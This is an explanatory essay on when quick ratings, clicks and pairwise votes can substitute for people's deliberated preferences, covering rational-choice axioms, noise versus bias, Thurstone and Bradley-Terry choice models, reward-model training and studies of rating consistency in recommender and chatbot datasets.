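# When quick ratings can stand in for deliberated preferences: random error, systematic bias and learning what people want

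## Quick ratings, deliberated preferences and the standard of rational choice

A recommender system is a program that chooses items, such as films, articles or video lectures, for a particular person. Most such systems learn what people want from quick ratings, which are judgments of liking or quality that people give within seconds, by a star score, a thumb, a click or a choice between two options. Chatbot developers collect similar judgments when they ask people to pick the better of two answers. A deliberated preference is what the same person would prefer after time, information and a chance to revise. It is much harder to collect, so it matters how often quick ratings agree with it.

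Suppose a student writing a thesis on recent Chinese history opens a video lecture that a recommender suggested. After 30 seconds she likes it because the sound is clear, the topic is right and the speaker seems to know the subject. She then spends five hours tracking down the sources and finds the lecture full of errors. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses a very similar case to introduce an experiment on predicting slow judgments from fast ones.

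For the thesis, the recommender should serve the student's later judgment. But Evans and colleagues grant that fast judgments may predict well what entertains people, and after dinner the same student may want only entertainment. Her click does not show whether entertainment is all she wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of a viewer who has just watched a video. She may want more like it, or she may think such videos are a waste of time and want something else, and her behaviour is consistent with either.

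Evans and colleagues observe that the 30-second reaction matches the five-hour verdict when the lecture is inaudible or off-topic, because the decisive fault is obvious at once. The two differ when only research would reveal the fault. In this example, a quick thumbs-down is therefore probably better evidence than a quick thumbs-up, since one early fault can be enough to ruin a lecture and most of the possible faults are still unexamined after a good first impression.

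Something close to the student's case happens on real video sites. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) describes a popular German video that encourages the mistaken idea that a moving body stores force. It had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. In the experiment, 149 physics learners were randomly assigned to watch one of two videos about force, which were equally long and equally easy to follow. One was correct and the other was built on common misconceptions. Both groups believed equally strongly that they had understood the topic, but the group that watched the faulty video had more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas afterwards. The learners did not rate the videos as they would on a public site, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that feeling they had understood a video would lead them to like it.

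Quick impressions can still be useful. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* summarises a meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal, which found that strangers' judgments from short observations correlated 0.39 with outcomes such as teacher effectiveness and supervisors' evaluations. Within the range they studied, longer observation did not make the judgments more accurate. But a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation in the outcomes unexplained.

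### Utility and the axioms

Decision theorists describe preferences with utility, a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Such numbers exist only if the preferences are coherent, and the axioms of rational choice state what coherence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the usual axioms, three of which matter most here.

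- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids of Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), violates it.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers lecture A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates it, and a dealer can charge her ten cents a swap for as long as she keeps trading round the circle.
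- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a raffle ticket for tea to an equally good ticket for coffee, whatever the losing tickets pay.

If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, the options can be ranked, and any numbers that preserve the ranking can serve as utilities. The distances between those numbers are meaningless. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to make them meaningful. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. Their theorem applies to anyone who satisfies the three axioms and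 continuity, which requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, the person is indifferent between the middle one and some lottery over the other two. Such a person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

The axioms of rational choice restrict how a person's preferences fit together but not what the person prefers, so a student who always ranks polished, false lectures above dull, accurate ones can satisfy every axiom.

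Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, avoids the student's problem by defining what people prefer as what they choose. Preferences are then complete, because people always end up choosing something, and a click after 30 seconds cannot misreport a preference because the click itself counts as the preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers have largely adopted this theory without considering alternatives. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. A quick rating can be wrong about what somebody prefers only if preferences are understood this way.

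### Wrong compared with what?

People tend to conflate three standards here: what a person would say after more time and information, what she would say after someone showed her an inconsistency in her own choices, and what a utility function that obeys the axioms implies. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), for instance, lists doing what a person would want if "rational and informed" as one possible goal for an AI system, which combines at least two standards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people towards better choices, likewise count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

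The student changed her mind because she had more time and information. Her first reaction was not inconsistent; she did not yet know about the errors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define an idealised form of this standard precisely. In his version, a person has a few days to answer a question and can use computers, run experiments and consult friends. She also has an imaginary oracle that instantly returns her own considered judgment on any other question, meaning whatever she would have answered after the same few days with the same oracle. This definition is deliberately circular. If J is the oracle's answers and R[J] is the answers she reaches with its help, then J is her considered judgment when J = R[J], so that another round of reflection changes nothing.

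If the answers may be partly random, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, but not that it is a good one. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that a bad answer might perpetuate itself around the loop. No one has such an oracle, so any deliberated preference that researchers measure, whether after five hours with the sources or five days, is an approximation.

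Showing people their inconsistencies is different because it adds no facts about the options. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) uses this exercise to define rationality. A way of behaving is rational for a person if she does not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Gilboa imagines a theorist explaining the independence axiom to two people whose choices between gambles violate it. One understands and wants to change her answers, while the other changes nothing. By Gilboa's definition, the first person's original choices were irrational and the second's were rational. He accepts this, and also accepts that which axioms count as rational depends on the person and has to be determined by experiment. A learning system that uses this standard may therefore still have to deal with a violation after the person has had it explained.

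Some researchers want AI systems to aim at a utility function that obeys the axioms of rational choice, because such a function cannot contain violations. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a system which merely imitates people will copy their lapses, and that axioms such as transitivity, on which people broadly agree, make a better target. But inconsistent preferences can usually be made consistent in more than one way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The median value of a mug was $7.12 among students who received one and could sell it back, and $3.12 among students who could choose between a mug and money. The difference looks unreasonable, but the axioms don't determine whether $7.12 is too high or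 $3.12 is too low.

This objection seems decisive against using the axioms alone. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality, with arguments like the stamp dealer example. Even if that defence succeeds, the axioms would not determine the price of the mug. It is also not obvious that more time would help, since there is little left to find out about a mug.

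Deliberation does not always produce a single preference for a quick rating to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences: those that reflection would complete in exactly one way, those it could complete in several ways, and those it could not complete at all. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models shoppers who form a preference about a product feature only when an AI agent's action brings it up, and notes that real people may also revise preferences they had already settled. The student's verdict on a lecture full of errors is about as firm as a deliberated preference can be. But between an accurate, tedious lecture and a lively one with a few slips, she might prefer either, depending on what she happened to think about first.

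### Noise and bias

Where a deliberated preference does exist, one can write a quick rating as

rating = utility + bias + random error

with utility measured in stars and standing for the deliberated preference. Random error, or noise, varies from one occasion to the next and averages out over many ratings. Bias pushes ratings in a predictable direction and remains however many are averaged. (Adding stars in this way assumes that the step from two to three is as large as the step from four to five, a habit that *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) counts among the standing faults of recommender research.)

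Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one star. The average of n independent ratings then has a standard error of 1/√n stars, or 0.1 for 100 ratings. Suppose also that an accurate lecture is truly better than an inaccurate one by 0.2 stars, but the inaccurate one has a more engaging speaker, which adds 0.3 stars to its ratings. On average, the inaccurate lecture is then rated 0.1 stars higher. With bell-shaped errors, the accurate lecture has the following chance of getting the higher average rating:

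| Ratings per lecture | Standard error of each average | Right order, no bias | Right order, bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 star | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 92% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

More data averages out the noise, but it also makes the wrong answer close to certain in the biased comparison. The 0.3 bias causes this error only because it applies to one lecture. If both speakers had been equally engaging, the bias would have cancelled out.

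*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a related equation for film ratings. Each rating is the sum of the film's common appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the personal match between member and film, and the noise of the occasion. Generosity cancels when comparing films rated by the same member. The equation has no separate term for a bias that many viewers share towards a particular film, so any such bias would be part of common appeal, and no quantity of quick ratings could separate it from merit. That requires other evidence, such as the judgments of a few people who have checked the sources.

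Research reviewed in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* has found such a bias in lectures. Students think they learn more from a teacher who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they don't. People often call both kinds of error noise. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page for the study by Evans and colleagues, describes quick judgments as "noisy labels" for slow ones. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It treats answer style as a source of bias, but classes both careless reading and voting by length, tone or formatting as noise. Errors from careless reading may well average out over many votes, but a shared taste for long answers will not.

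### What "stand in" requires

Quick ratings can stand in for deliberated preferences when, once pooled, they rank the options in the same order as deliberation would. A high correlation with deliberated ratings doesn't guarantee this. Suppose people would, after deliberation, rate six lectures 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.8 and 5 stars, and their quick ratings match except that the top two are swapped. The correlation is 0.997, but a recommender that picks the lecture with the highest quick rating will choose the 4.8-star lecture over the 5-star one.

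Chen and colleagues report both measures for real forecasts. Members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films they had not seen, and the researchers could check 551 of the guesses against later ratings. The guesses correlated 0.69 with those ratings, while predictions from recommenders that the researchers trained correlated 0.54 to 0.59. Given two films that a member later rated differently, the guesses ordered them correctly 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. MovieLens's own predictions correlated 0.34 and ordered 56% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither a guess nor a later star rating is a deliberated preference in the full sense, but the results show that a respectable correlation can accompany mediocre ordering, and that a clear lead in correlation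 need not mean a clear lead in ordering.

Medical statisticians met the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that replace a slower outcome such as survival in a drug trial. According to *Informed decision-making*, the statistician Ross Prentice required a surrogate not only to predict the true outcome but also to give unambiguous information about how treatments differ in their effect on it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his criteria a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even meeting them does not rule out what *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* calls the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes. Similarly, a lecture site that coached speakers to look at the camera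 and cut the time they spent checking facts might well raise its quick ratings while making its lectures less accurate.

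## The model that treats a rating as utility plus random error

Most systems that learn from quick ratings assume that a rating equals utility plus random error, with no systematic bias. For choices between two options, this assumption gives the noisy-choice model, in which the chance that someone chooses an option rises smoothly with its utility advantage over the other.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that each specimen evokes a value that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen happens to evoke the higher value. If the values follow a bell curve, the share of occasions on which A wins reveals how far apart the two specimens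 typically are:

u(A) − u(B) = z × √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

Here z is A's share of wins converted into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.61 for 73%), σA and σB are the sizes of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone gave reasons why r might be positive or negative. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the errors rise together and partly cancel. But a very fine specimen can make the one next to it look worse. Because every pair could have its own r, the full equation has more unknowns than data. Thurstone's simplest version assumes that r is zero and that all the fluctuations are the same size.

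In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that does not use the bell curve. Each option has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula for chess in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) point out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sport as its main applications. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula to any number of options, so that the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden connected it to utilities that depend on measurable attributes, such as the cost and duration of a journey.

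If A's strength is exp(βu(A)), the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The rationality parameter β measures how strongly utility differences affect choices. When β is zero, the rater chooses each of two options 50% of the time, whatever their utilities. When the utilities differ by 1, the rater chooses the better option 62% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% if β is 1 and 99% if β is 5.

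### Two derivations

Thurstone's account leads to the same formula if the errors follow a different curve. Suppose that the value an option evokes is βu plus an independent error from the Gumbel distribution, one of the extreme-value distributions, for which the chance of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write a for exp(βu(A)) and b for exp(βu(B)). The chance that B's value lies below x is then exp(−b e^(−x)), and the density of A's value at x is a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and integrating over all x, with t = e^(−x), gives A's chance of winning:

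P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt = a / (a + b)

One reason to consider the Gumbel distribution is that the largest of many random quantities tends to follow it, whereas their average tends to follow a bell curve. Thompson and Singh, as summarised by Hamilton and colleagues, use this fact to argue that Thurstone's model follows if a person's impression of an option is the average of many small sensations, and Bradley and Terry's follows if it is the strongest sensation alone. Viewers' choices can hardly show whether they judge a lecture by its average minute or its best one, because the two models' choice probabilities always differ by less than one percentage point once their scales are matched.

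The other derivation starts from what an observer doesn't know. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and attention settle for something good enough. Suppose a viewer chooses among three lectures with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and an observer knows only that her choices achieve an average utility of 10/7, or about 1.43. She might choose the best lecture 3/7 of the time and the middle one 4/7, or the best 5/7 of the time and the worst 2/7. Assuming either pattern would mean assuming something about her that the observer doesn't know. Of the patterns with this average, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the greatest uncertainty about her next choice, has her choosing the best lecture 4/7 of the time, the middle one 2/7 and the worst 1/7. Each extra unit of utility doubles the probability that she chooses a lecture, which is the noisy-choice model with β = ln 2,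 or about 0.69. In general, maximising entropy for a given average utility makes the probabilities proportional to exp(βu), and a higher average means a higher β.

This makes the model a sensible default for an observer who knows only how much utility a person loses on average through her errors. The derivation is not evidence that people choose this way, and Luce doubted that the entropy principle applied to choice. It also captures Simon's idea only loosely, because someone who takes the first acceptable lecture on a list will favour lectures near the top, which is a predictable error. The derivation leaves out bias because it assumes the observer knows of none. If the observer also knew how often viewers choose engaging speakers, that second constraint would add a separate term for engaging speakers to the formula.

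### From choices back to utilities

Suppose viewers choose lecture A over lecture B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) are ln(73/27) = 0.99. Under the model, the log-odds equal β times the utility gap, so with β = 1 the estimated gap is 0.99. With only 100 comparisons, this estimate is not very precise; its standard error is about 0.23, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44.

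A β of 0.5 with a gap of 1.99 fits the same data equally well, as does a β of 0.1 with a gap of 9.9. Only the product of β and the gap enters the formula, so no number of comparisons can distinguish viewers who care a great deal about the difference but choose carelessly from viewers who care little and choose carefully. Analysts therefore usually set β to 1, which makes the unit of utility the gap that produces a 73% share. The zero is still arbitrary, since adding 5 to every utility leaves every gap unchanged. The scale is not, since doubling every score would turn the 73% into 88%, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the scores in such models as "scale-free".

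The ratios between gaps are still meaningful if β is the same for every pair, but not if some options are harder to judge than others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. Impressions of B fluctuate 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C fluctuate 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. Judges prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons, and C to B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. The same problem arises when judges pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

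### Fitting scores to many comparisons

A chatbot developer usually has a great many comparisons, each between two answers to the same question. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score an answer, including answers that nobody has rated. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the sum over all comparisons of

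log(1 + exp(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

A comparison adds 0.05 to the sum if the chosen answer already scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that developers may ask raters how much better an answer is (on an eight-point scale for early Claude models), but that almost everyone then trains only on which answer won.

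Suppose lecture A beats lecture B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 62 of 100 and A beats C in 80 of 100. The maximum-likelihood scores are 1.43 for A, 0.46 for B and 0 for C, which imply win rates of 72%, 61% and 81%. Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, so they can't match all three observed percentages exactly, but they do reproduce each lecture's total number of wins (153, 89 and 58). Given how often each pair was compared, the scores depend only on these totals. If one lecture had won every comparison, its best-fitting score would be infinite, a problem that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* addresses.

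When people's choices do not fit the model, maximum likelihood still produces scores. Suppose lecture A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 73 and C beats A in 73. Each lecture wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although viewers had a clear favourite in each. If the site had compared A with B 1,000 times, with the same 73% result, the best-fitting scores would rank A first, C second and B last. The model would then predict that A wins 60% of its comparisons with C, although C actually wins 73% of them.

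*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result behind this example. If no scores reproduce the true probabilities, maximum likelihood finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to them on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A ranking can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to show.

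A good fit doesn't prove that utilities exist either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model always fits when a developer builds each pair by drawing the winner from one source and the loser independently from another. The scores then measure how much more likely each answer is to come from the winners' source than from the losers', and nobody needs to have preferred one answer to another.

Star ratings need a further assumption, because a viewer who gives four stars isn't choosing between two lectures. Statisticians often assume that the viewer perceives the lecture as having some value, equal to utility plus random error, and has four cut-points that divide the scale into five bands. The rating is the number of the band that contains the value. For example, a lecture might have utility 1, with cut-points at −2, −1, 0 and 2 and errors that follow the logistic distribution, which is the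 distribution of the difference between two Gumbel errors. The lecture gets five stars if the value is above 2, which has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The probabilities of four, three, two and one stars are 46%, 15%, 7% and 5%. A stricter viewer, with every cut-point one unit higher, gives the same lecture five stars only 12% of the time.

Cut-points remove the need to assume that the steps between stars are equal. Simpler systems instead treat the number of stars itself as utility plus error. Under either version, a viewer who likes everything looks the same as one who is generous with stars.

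### What the model commits its user to

Anyone who uses the noisy-choice model accepts at least seven claims about people's choices. Each has a natural test.

| Commitment | Test |
|---|---|
| One utility per option | Split the data by person, day or setting. The gaps should agree, apart from chance. |
| Error that favours neither side | Offer two identical options, or swap left and right. Neither position should win more than half the time. |
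| Independence between occasions | Check whether one person's successive choices agree more often than the fitted probabilities imply. |
| No effect of other options | Add a third option. The odds between the original two should not change. |
| Stochastic transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. |
| Log-odds that sum to zero around any cycle | Add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. |
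| The same order under every response mode | Ask for choices, scores and prices. All should rank the options alike. |

The assumption that each option has one utility fails when a site pools choices from viewers with different tastes. If half the viewers choose lecture A over lecture B 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, the pooled share is 50% and the lectures get equal scores, although no viewer is indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that comparisons of two options cannot identify such hidden groups of raters, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three options.

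When errors are correlated across occasions, the data look more informative than they are. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to a statistical software package, states that the usual fitting method assumes all contests are independent. If ten viewers make ten choices each, and each viewer's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 100 choices estimate the average about as precisely as 36 independent ones would.

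The claim that other options have no effect is Luce's choice axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard objection, a commuter takes her car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If she doesn't care about colour, the axiom implies that she will now take the car and each bus a third of the time. But one would expect her to keep taking the car half the time and split the rest between the two buses.

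Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the property "quite unrealistic" in many situations and propose a model with correlated errors. Even McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls it "sometimes undesirable". The mistake is assuming that the errors are independent, since whatever puts the commuter off the red bus on a wet morning also puts her off the blue one.

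Comparing two options at a time cannot reveal this problem. Choices would split 50-50 between the car and the red bus, the car and the blue bus, and the two buses, so equal scores for all three would fit perfectly. The problem appears when a recommender uses such scores to predict what viewers will pick from a page of ten lectures, three of which are identical.

The cycle condition is stricter than stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, transitivity requires A to beat C at least 73% of the time. The noisy-choice model requires 88%, because it adds the log-odds of the two choices, which are 0.99 each. A result of 75% would satisfy transitivity, but with enough data it would refute the model.

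Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, observe that researchers nearly always assume this kind of additivity and rarely check it. They study comparisons with a numerical result, such as a points margin. Under additivity, average margins sum to zero around a cycle, just as log-odds do. Their test fits one score per option and checks whether the remaining discrepancies are too large to be due to chance. It detected persistent cycles among teams in American professional basketball.

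The test can detect a violation of additivity only if the data include three options that have each been compared with the other two and whose average margins don't sum to zero. A chatbot dataset with only two answers to each question has no such trios. Some pair of scores always fits a single percentage, so the additivity assumption will fit any one question whether or not it is true, and that fit is no evidence for it.

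The model can fail a test even when people's preferences are coherent. Suppose a viewer is torn between a lecture on Chinese history and one on jazz, and chooses each half the time. The site then adds a second copy of the history lecture with slightly better sound. She chooses the better copy over the original 99% of the time, but over the jazz lecture perhaps 51% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model requires 99% there too, because it adds the log-odds of the better copy over the original, which are 4.6, to those of the original over the jazz lecture, which are zero. Yet her preferences may satisfy every axiom of rational choice. Her errors about the two copies are nearly identical, so they cancel when she compares them. Thurstone's r allows for such correlated errors, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not.

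Disagreement between response modes, such as choosing and rating, is stronger evidence of bias. If errors are about equally large for both options, random error can explain why people choose A over B one day and give B more stars the next, but not why they choose A more often over thousands of occasions and still give B the higher average rating. A stable reversal means at least one of the two modes is biased relative to the deliberated preference.

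For quick ratings, the commitment that matters most is error that favours neither side, and quick ratings alone can test only part of it. Swapping positions exposes a habit of choosing whatever is on the left. It does not expose a shared weakness for engaging speakers. If b is the bias towards each option, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β([u(A) + b(A)] − [u(B) + b(B)])))

The sum u + b is still one number per option, so the choices it produces are transitive and their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. An inaccurate lecture gets a higher score than an accurate one if its speaker is engaging enough to outweigh its errors, and the data still pass every test in the table except, perhaps, the one that compares response modes. That test also misses the bias if viewers overrate engaging speakers equally in choices and in star ratings.

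Changing the error curve does not help. McFadden describes a method by Charles Manski that needs no particular curve because it finds the utilities that predict the most choices correctly. But it too would rank the inaccurate lecture higher, since viewers choose that lecture more often. The economist Yves Breitmoser suggests that applying any model of random choice requires some assumptions about its mathematical form that nobody can test directly.

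Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that his percentages are "merely proportions of similar judgments", not shares of correct ones. He had in mind qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which have no objective measure. The student with the history thesis, however, can check her quick choices against her later verdict on the lecture.

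## How well people reproduce their own ratings

The simplest test of a quick rating is to ask the same person for it again. If a rating is utility plus bias plus random error, and the utility and bias haven't changed, subtracting the first rating from the second leaves only the difference between the two errors. When the errors are independent and equally large, this difference has √2 times the standard deviation of a single error, so researchers can measure the size of the random error without knowing what anybody really prefers. They can't detect bias this way, because a viewer who gives a lecture an extra star for its engaging speaker will probably do so both times.

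Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, asked 100 users of an early email-based film recommender to rate the same films again, on a scale of 1 to 10, six weeks after the first time. Only 22 replied, and the researchers dropped three who had evidently copied their first ratings, since their two sets matched perfectly. For the other 19, the correlation between the two sets was 0.83. These 19 were volunteers from a group whose members had rated an average of 183 films each, so casual viewers may well be less consistent.

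The correlation between a viewer's two ratings of the same film limits how accurate any recommender can be. If a rating is T + E, where T is the part that stays the same and E is the error, then the two ratings share only T, and their correlation is var(T)/(var(T) + var(E)). A correlation of 0.83 means that 83% of the variance in ratings is stable and 17% is error. A recommender that predicted T exactly still couldn't predict E, so its correlation with a single rating would be √0.83, or about 0.91. This is higher than 0.83 because T, unlike the viewer's earlier rating, contains no error. In principle, then, a recommender could predict a viewer's next rating of a film better than her last rating of it does.

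The predictions of Hill and colleagues' program correlated 0.62 with users' ratings, compared with 0.22 for the ratings of two well-known critics. Dividing 0.62 by 0.91 gives 0.68, an estimate of the program's correlation with T. Most of the program's errors therefore came from something other than random error in the users' ratings. But T includes bias as well as utility, so a program could reach the ceiling of 0.91 and still recommend the wrong films.

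### The "magic barrier"

*Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) noted that many new algorithms predicted people's film ratings with an average error of 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and that all of them performed about equally well once tuned. It speculated that the field was reaching a "magic barrier" set by people's own variability. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, define the barrier as the standard deviation of the random error in ratings. Even a recommender that knew each person's average rating of each film would have a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of this size.

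The average miss of 0.73 stars was probably well above the barrier. In one re-rating experiment with films, the root-mean-square difference between people's ratings of the same film on different occasions ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars. Both ratings contain noise, so dividing by √2 gives a barrier of 0.39 to 0.58 stars. With bell-shaped errors, a perfect recommender would then miss by an average of 0.31 to 0.46 stars. For noise alone to produce an average miss of 0.73, the root-mean-square difference between people's repeated ratings would have to be about 1.3 stars. The experiment and the algorithms used different viewers and films, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

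Said and Bellogín collected 6,299 repeat ratings from 306 users of the film site Moviepilot. Their formula measures how far each rating lies from the average of a user's two ratings of the same film. Because that average always lies between the two ratings, the formula gives only half the true variance of the noise, and the resulting barrier should be multiplied by √2. They also found that people who give similar ratings to similar films, such as films of the same genre, tend to have a lower barrier, and that recommenders make smaller errors for them. This offers an easy way to guess whose ratings are noisy, though the ratings of a viewer who reliably loves good westerns and hates bad ones would wrongly look noisy.

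Asking people to rate items again also reduces the noise. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had users re-rate items and found that cleaning the data this way made recommendations considerably more accurate. With Hill and colleagues' figures, averaging two ratings would cut the share of noise from 17% to 9%. Averaging would not remove an influence that affects both ratings. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) found that people's ratings move towards the prediction a recommender shows them, so two ratings may agree closely because the site showed the same prediction both times.

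### A noisy preference or none at all

People sometimes answer questions about which they have no opinion, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Respondents give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can change greatly when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found only low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this finding to the ratings used to train chatbots.

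Averaging someone's repeated ratings can reveal her preference only if she has one. If a viewer's ratings of a lecture scatter around four stars, the average of enough of them will be close to four. If she has no view of the lecture, the average reflects only her habits with the scale. Similarly, if she has no preference between two options, the noisy-choice model would treat whatever influences her choice, such as which option comes first, as a difference in utility.

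Low agreement between two occasions could also mean that people changed their minds. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third occasion helps to separate real change from random error. Suppose ratings correlate 0.80 between consecutive occasions and 0.76 between the first and third. If opinions drift gradually and errors are independent, the reliability of a single rating is 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.76, or 0.84, and opinions themselves correlate 0.95 from one occasion to the next. If many people have no opinion and the rest never change theirs, all three correlations will be low and roughly equal.

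### Inconsistent ratings of chatbots

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They then compared the ratings each person gave for pairs of prompts that scored at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

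These percentages don't show that people lack preferences. Fifteen points is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired ratings, so if the noise is normally distributed, about 32% of differences would be at least that large.

The percentages also depend heavily on which pairs count as similar. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one request is more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the worse request a clearly higher harm rating, as the researchers expected. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical chatbot answers, so some of the other inconsistencies may reflect real differences between answers. A wider pool of PRISM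 pairs, in the paper's appendix, gives a rate of about 55% instead of 19.9%.

The extreme cases are harder to attribute to ordinary noise. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a friendly greeting with an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The average, 53, would enter a reward model's training data as a lukewarm opinion of the greeting. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 100-point gap is more than six times the 15-point threshold.

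The averages for the three equivalent pairs show when such inconsistency matters:

| Request, in two wordings | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

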